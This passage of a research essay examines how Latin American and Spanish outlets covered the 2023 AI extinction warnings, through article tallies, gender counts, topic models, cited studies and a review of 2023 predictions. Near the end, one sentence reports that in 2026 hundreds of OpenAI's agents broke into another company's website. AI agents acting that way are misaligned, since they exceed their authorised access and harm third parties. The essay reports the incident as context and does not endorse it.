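The later articles also frequently name the New York Times and the Washington Post, because Chilean sites were reprinting their stories in whole or in part. The archive behind the other study doesn't mark reprinted texts, so the researchers could not tell how much of the apparently Chilean coverage came from abroad. Chilean readers could have read about Hinton's warnings in a reprinted article by Cade Metz, as readers of Folha and O Globo did.

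### Whom the papers treat as an authority

*Inteligencia artificial y género en la prensa chilena* (Humeres, Vega-Poblete and colleagues, 2026) examined how the same four newspapers presented men and women in 12,531 articles from 2020 to 2025. References to men and women are fairly easy to count in Spanish because most words for occupations have a masculine and a feminine form. The researchers listed pairs such as "experto" and "experta", grouped them by type of role, and used a computer to count each form. They left out words like "líder" and "CEO", which are the same for both sexes.

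| Kind of word | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and power (president, founder, director) | 17,105 | 4,541 | 79% |
| Expertise (scientist, researcher, engineer) | 12,703 | 4,169 | 75% |
| Victims (affected, injured) | 643 | 432 | 60% |
| General words (man, woman, boy, girl) | 7,238 | 6,285 | 54% |
| All | 37,689 | 15,427 | 71% |

Overall, masculine forms appear 2.4 times as often as feminine ones, and the gap is widest for leadership. These counts are rough. Spanish uses the masculine for a person whose sex is unknown, which inflates the men's total, while "científica", counted as a word for a woman expert, is also the adjective in "comunidad científica" (scientific community), which inflates the women's. A count of names avoids both problems and shows a larger gap: men make up 81.5% of the 265 people whom the papers named at least ten times.

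Donald Trump comes first with 805 mentions and Elon Musk second with 687. Sam Altman has 295, fewer than Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, with 410. Humeres and colleagues don't mention Hinton, but they discuss only a few of the 265 names, so this doesn't show that the newspapers ignored him.

The number of mentions measures fame better than authority. Taylor Swift is the foreign woman named most often, and two of the most-named Chilean women, Evelyn Matthei and Jeannette Jara, ran for president in 2025. Musk was in the news for Twitter, Tesla and his work for Trump as well as for AI. His lead over Altman doesn't prove that Chilean journalists thought he knew more about the dangers, but it helps explain why an editor would associate the pause letter with him.

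The researchers closely read 50 articles for each of three categories (power, expertise and victims). They found that the papers usually presented men as founders or inventors. Women experts appeared more often in connection with education, ethics, regulation or health, and writers tended to list their degrees and prizes, as if to convince readers of their expertise.

One of the examples is weaker than the researchers suggest. When Etcheverry became science minister, La Tercera observed that she was not a scientist, unlike her predecessors, but had experience that politicians of all parties respected. The researchers treat this as a comparison with men, but her immediate predecessor, Silvia Díaz, was a woman. The newspaper was more likely comparing the ministers' training.

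The pattern was strongest in Diario Financiero, where 74% of the counted words were masculine, and weakest in La Cuarta, at 64%. If the pattern holds, it would have favored the people giving the warnings over their critics. Musk, Altman and Hinton were famous for companies or inventions, while many of the critics, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Nuria Oliver, were women who talked about ethics and present harms. A newspaper that gives more weight to founders than to ethicists would tend to publish the warnings and leave out the objections, even if its editors had no opinion on extinction. Nobody has tested this on Chilean articles about the warnings.

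The same researchers noticed that the newspapers held someone responsible for some harms but not others. El Mercurio reported in 2024 that AI would affect 2.6 million Chilean jobs within a year, and articles like this treated automation as something that happens to a country, with no one responsible. When schoolboys used AI to make sexual images of classmates, La Cuarta's headline identified a culprit and victims. The researchers think readers will see automation as inevitable and abuses like the schoolboys' as something the law can stop.

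## How often each reading appeared, and how the outlets compare

Of the articles discussed so far, 29 from Latin American outlets and six from El País are mainly about the three warnings. Of the 29 Latin American articles, 20 mainly just relay a warning, five have an alarmed tone, three treat a warning as hype or a distraction, and one presents the pause as futile.

These numbers cover only articles that were still easy to find years later, and eight of the 29 come from one newspaper, El Cronista, so they are not rates for the Latin American press. None come from Clarín, though it may well have covered all three warnings.

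### The tally

| Outlet | Warning | Articles | Origin | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folha | Pause letter | 1 | BBC News Brasil | Relay |
| Folha, O Globo | Hinton | 2 | New York Times | Relay, with a futility argument from Hinton |
| Estadão | Pause letter | 1 | Staff | Futility, from academics |
| Crusoé, The Rio Times | Pause letter | 2 | Staff | Relay |
| Tecmasters | Pause letter | 1 | Staff | Alarm |
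| La Nación | Pause letter | 1 | Columnist | Closest to hype |
| El Cronista | Pause letter | 2 | Staff | Relay, one bordering on alarm |
| El Cronista | Pause letter | 1 | Apertura magazine | Hype, from the writer; distraction, from critics |
| El Cronista | Hinton | 3 | Staff (2), Financial Times (1) | Relay, one bordering on alarm |
| El Cronista | Extinction statement | 1 | Financial Times | Relay |
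| El Cronista | Several | 1 | Staff | Relay |
| La Voz | Pause letter | 1 | Editorial | Mild alarm |
| La Voz | Hinton | 2 | Staff with TN (1), AP (1) | Relay (staff), alarm (AP) |
| El Mercurio de Antofagasta | Pause letter | 1 | Agency | Mild alarm |
| Latina, La Verdad de Monagas, MercoPress | Pause letter | 3 | Agencies | Relay |
| Primicias | Pause letter | 1 | Staff | Alarm |
| Primicias | Hinton | 1 | Staff | Relay |
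| Primicias | Extinction statement | 1 | AFP | Relay, with one sentence close to hype |
| OnCuba | Hinton | 1 | AP, rewritten | Relay, with critics close to distraction |
| Plaza de Armas | Extinction statement | 1 | Probably an agency | Relay |
| La Jornada | Several | 1 | Columnist | Hype and distraction |
| El País | Pause letter | 2 | Staff (1), columnist (1) | Relay (staff), distraction (column) |
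| El País | Hinton | 2 | Staff | Relay, with a futility argument from Hinton in one |
| El País | Extinction statement | 2 | Unsigned (1), staff (1) | Relay (unsigned); hype and distraction, mostly from sources (staff) |

The count leaves out articles that mention a warning while covering something else, such as the alarming BBC explainer on the three stages of AI that Folha ran on 29 May. It also leaves out CartaCapital's report on Hinton, because the study that quotes it gives too little of the text to classify. The readings for The Rio Times and for El País's first reports on the pause letter and Hinton are based only on headlines.

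Some articles could reasonably be classified the other way. If the two borderline El Cronista articles were counted as alarmed, the Latin American totals would be 18 relayed and seven alarmed.

An article's origin made some difference. Foreign agencies, newspapers and broadcasters supplied 13 of the 29 articles, and 11 of those simply relay the news. Latin American outlets wrote the other 16, and nine of those do the same. All four skeptical articles are among these 16. Romani (2023) in Estadão is a news report, and the others are two columns and a magazine article. Researchers who collect only news reports, as Ribeiro did, would miss the columns.

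The skepticism was also aimed mainly at the pause letter, which is a bit odd, because the commercial version of the hype argument fits the extinction statement better. But all three Latin American reports on the statement relay it. Four days later, in La Jornada, Silvia Ribeiro accused technology magnates of spreading such messages, but she argued mostly against the letter. Only El País asked at length why the people building AI were signing. Three reports are too few to show that editors in the region were less suspicious of the statement.

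Few of these outlets had a consistent line. El Cronista published everything from a hype argument to a headline about a "catastrophic danger", partly because it took articles from several suppliers. Primicias turned the pause letter into five threats to people and then covered Hinton's warnings without much alarm. El País had the widest range, with an interview, a hostile column and a long investigation of motives that appeared only four days after its uncritical report on the extinction statement.

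### Tone across the region

ILIA, the Latin American AI Index, has by far the largest count for the region. Its researchers collected 17,384 online news articles from late 2022 to May 2023 that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning. A program rated 42% of them positive, 12.6% negative and the rest neutral. The period includes the pause letter and most of the coverage of Hinton's departure, but at most two days of coverage of the extinction statement.

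The index divides 12 countries into five groups. Brazil, a group of its own, had almost twice the average share of negative articles, which would be roughly a quarter. Ecuador and Colombia together had the highest share of positive articles. In Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, 9% of articles were negative, compared with 51% of Twitter messages. Across the region, Twitter users were more often negative than positive (31% against 23%), so newspaper coverage of AI was much more positive than the posts on Twitter.

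The researchers warn that they had no access to several important news outlets and that Twitter overrepresents some groups. The Brazilian figure still looks plausible, since it is close to what Essenfelder and Ranieri found in Folha and O Globo with a different method.

None of this shows how newspapers read the warnings, because an article's tone towards AI is separate from its view of a warning. Silvia Ribeiro and Nakagawa of Tecmasters both wrote hostile articles about AI, which a program would probably rate negative. But Nakagawa believed that AI could kill everyone, while Ribeiro thought the idea was a diversion. The La Nación columnist, who was optimistic about technology, also thought the fears were exaggerated. Sorting by tone would group Ribeiro with Nakagawa and separate her from the columnist, who shared some of her doubts.

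Brazil's negative share may therefore be higher because its editors published more about fake news, or more articles like Ribeiro's, rather than because they took Hinton more seriously.

The index's researchers found that the news focused on business and production, with little about ethics or harmful bias. People on Twitter discussed both much more. The mix of subjects varied little between countries, but the tone differed.

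### What Brazilian sites covered after the warnings

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) covers July 2023 to February 2024. Because that period begins a month after the extinction statement, the study can show what Brazilian sites were writing about once the statement was no longer new, but not how they first reported it.

The study started with 7,514 articles containing the phrase "inteligência artificial" from 13 popular news outlets. To drop passing mentions, it scored how important the phrase was in each article and kept the upper half, plus any article with the phrase in its title. This left 3,560 articles.

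Hernandes and Corsi sorted these mainly by topic modelling, in which a program finds categories without a preset list by looking for words that tend to occur in the same articles. In the Brazilian articles, for example, it grouped the words for actor, strike, studio, union and screenwriter. They then read the ten most typical articles in each group and gave it a name, in this case the Hollywood strike. The program treats every article as a mixture of groups, so a story about a strike can also belong partly to a group about films.

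The largest groups were:

| Topic | Articles |
|---|---|
| AI at work | 1,089 |
| New products and how to use them | 632 |
| Dilemmas and misuse, mainly fake images | 524 |
| Finance and share prices | 342 |
| Elections and regulation | 290 |
| Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI | 143 |

The first two topics make up almost half of the collection. No topic is about extinction risk, either in this model or in a second one that the researchers ran as a check.

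Topic models are poor at finding rare subjects, so their results don't show that Brazilian sites ignored extinction. The second model could only form groups of at least 40 articles. Articles about extinction could be in its group on international affairs and regulation, whose most typical words include "risks" and "security", or in another group whose typical words include "human" and "humans". The two models' groupings matched only moderately, with a score of 0.45 on a scale where one means perfect agreement and zero means chance.

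Hernandes and Corsi also counted names, and 15 of the 20 most frequent were connected with large technology companies. ChatGPT came first with 2,922 mentions, while Altman had 1,070 and Musk had 798. The Superior Electoral Court, which was writing rules on AI for the 2024 elections, had 494.

The word for racism appears only 52 times, mostly in reports on those electoral rules, which listed racist content among the things platforms should remove. The sites also paid little attention to surveillance, although by April 2024 researchers had mapped 209 facial-recognition projects for policing and public security in Brazil. Critics feared the warnings would push harms like these out of the news, but in this collection, articles about office work and new gadgets took up far more space than extinction did.

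### The missing region

Research on other parts of the world gives a rough idea of how common the subject was, but hardly any studies cover Latin America. *La cobertura sobre IA en los medios de comunicación* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 journal articles on how the media cover AI, 23 of which looked only at English-language media. Among the studies of particular countries, it lists one each for Argentina, Brazil and Chile, and the Brazilian one also covers Portugal. Sanguinetti searched in English and only for journal articles, so he would have missed dissertations like Ribeiro's.

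Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured how often journalists mentioned existential risk. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that reported a harm or a possible harm from AI. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of these articles in Europe and 6.7% in North America. The average across all regions was 7.2%, compared with 50.6% for risks to society such as job losses and political deception.

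The sample includes no Latin American country, as Allaham and colleagues acknowledge. Their later comparison, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), also leaves out Latin America. It covers the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

The percentages also look high because they leave out articles that report no harm. Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of all 42,853 articles. The same rate in Hernandes and Corsi's collection would give about 100 articles, many with only a sentence or two on the subject, and these would probably not form a topic of their own. The Brazilian results are therefore consistent with Brazilian journalists mentioning extinction about as often as journalists elsewhere.

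English-language news, which supplied many of the articles in the tally, had taken on a more anxious tone by the time of the warnings. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after it, up to 31 May 2023. The study covered 5,846 articles from 18 popular American, British and Indian news sites, and used a program to label the kind of situation described in each sentence about AI. The share of labels for warnings tripled between the two periods.

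They also read 400 sentences about danger themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, but mentions of vague threats also roughly doubled. The pause letter appeared four months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't explain the whole change.

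Björklund is also the critic of the pause letter whose comments were missing from Latina's version of the Reuters story.

### Why so many articles only relayed the warnings

Dependence on foreign suppliers is the most obvious explanation. Hernandes and Corsi note that most AI development happens outside Brazil and that its newsrooms are short of money. The most common four-word phrase in the articles they studied was "The New York Times", though some of those mentions concern the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. BBC texts dominated their topic on dilemmas and misuse.

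This explains why the same wording, and sometimes the same mistake, appeared in several countries, but not why critics were missing, since Reuters and AFP had both quoted some in English. Nine of the 16 local articles in the tally also just relayed the news, which can't be attributed to a foreign agency.

A shortage of specialist reporters may explain some of the differences between outlets. Hernandes and Corsi point out that specialists are expensive, and that the general reporters who replace them tend to write less critically about complicated subjects. A specialist would probably have caught El Cronista's mistaken claim that the letter asked OpenAI to stop updating ChatGPT. El País had a technology section, whose reporters interviewed Hinton and wrote the article on the signers' motives.

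But technology publications were not always critical. The article with the most alarmed tone in the tally came from a technology site. The two technology sites in the Brazilian study concentrated on products and barely covered AI in elections. Hernandes and Corsi cite earlier research that found five technology sites each published about 50 articles a day, a pace that leaves reporters little time to interview skeptical academics.

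Reliance on companies for information is a good explanation for the favorable tone of AI news in general, but its effect on coverage of a warning is less clear. In May 2023 the heads of AI companies were among those giving the warnings, so a reporter who trusted them would have passed on the extinction statement without asking about their interests, as the three reports in the tally did. Such a reporter might also have defended the companies against the pause letter, as the founders of Character.AI did in Folha, but hardly any of the articles do this.

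I find the timing of news a better explanation for the missing critics.

The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement were each a one-day story. Critics needed a day or two to respond, and by then editors had usually moved on to other news. Reuters published its story about researchers who disowned the pause letter two days after first reporting on the letter.

Hernandes and Corsi found the same pattern in Brazil, where outlets tended to publish more about AI on the same days. On each of the four busiest days, one event accounted for 36% to 56% of the articles. These events were the launch of Google's chatbot Bard in Brazil, a jump in Nvidia's share price, and the new electoral rules, which were the main event on two of the days. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which put extreme risks on governments' agendas, produced no such peak.

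Editors' preferences probably contributed to the large differences between outlets in the same country, such as La República and El Comercio in Peru or Folha and O Globo in Brazil. Timing doesn't explain these differences. Nobody seems to have asked the editors, judging by Sanguinetti, who singles out a Canadian study as an exception because its researchers also surveyed journalists.

### Testing the distraction argument

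The distraction argument includes the testable claim that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

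The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

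One result favors the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by luck, so they applied a correction. The result then fell just short of the usual standard for significance. They repeated the test in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, and found no such drop.

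This is good evidence against the idea that a reader's capacity to worry about AI is fixed. It is much weaker evidence about the priorities of newspapers and governments, which were Lazar and colleagues' concern, because each participant saw only one kind of headline, and seeing it didn't displace any other kind. None of the participants were from Latin America, where readers may have different worries to begin with.

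The Brazilian figures are more relevant to whether the warnings crowded out other news, and they don't support the critics' account very well. There were hundreds of articles on fake images, elections and regulation, while extinction had no topic of its own. The Chilean papers already published little about racial discrimination or insecure work before 2023, so the warnings can't have caused that neglect.

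### The predictions of 2023 in late 2026

Several of the articles contained predictions, or claims about what AI could do, that later events have tested:

| Claim in 2023 | Where it appeared | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would pause | Academics in Estadão | Right: no lab stopped for six months |
| ChatGPT would vanish as fast as it had grown | Miguel Nicolelis, in Revista Fórum | Wrong |
| Language models only repeat what they have read, like parrots | Silvia Ribeiro, in La Jornada | Hard to maintain after a model supplied the idea for proving Erdős's conjecture |
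| AI was unlikely to gain greater powers of reasoning | Kerstin Dautenhahn, in an AFP text at Radiónica | Wrong |
| People who learn to solve general problems would keep up with AI | A columnist in La Nación | Much less safe than it looked |
| Fake photos, videos and text would flood the public | Hinton, in most reports on him | Largely right: La Nación's editors treated fakes as a familiar problem by 2025 |
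| AI might overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years | Hinton, in El País | The period begins in 2028 |

People who doubted that a pause would happen made much more accurate predictions than those who expected AI to stall. Bianchi and his colleagues only had to be right about how companies and governments behave when they compete. Those who expected a stall were making a technical forecast, and most gave a reason that applied to the chatbots of early 2023 rather than to what engineers might build next.

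The table can't show whether the alarmed articles were right. Humanity's survival to 2026 isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's warning, because he was writing about machines more capable than any that existed in 2023. Progress in AI doesn't by itself show that such machines would kill anyone. But one of the milder fears, Hinton's 2023 worry about systems that write and run their own code, has come closer to happening. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's website.

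The claim that executives issued warnings for commercial reasons is also hard to check, but their later behavior is relevant. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, recalled that Altman and other technology leaders had warned the US Congress of existential risks in 2023 and asked for extensive, preventive regulation, including an agency to license AI models. They wrote that the message in Congress was very different by mid-2025, which they attributed partly to the industry's new alliance with the Trump government.

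The message changed again in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed. This could be read as executives talking about danger when it suits them, or as a reasonable change of mind after the recent break-in.
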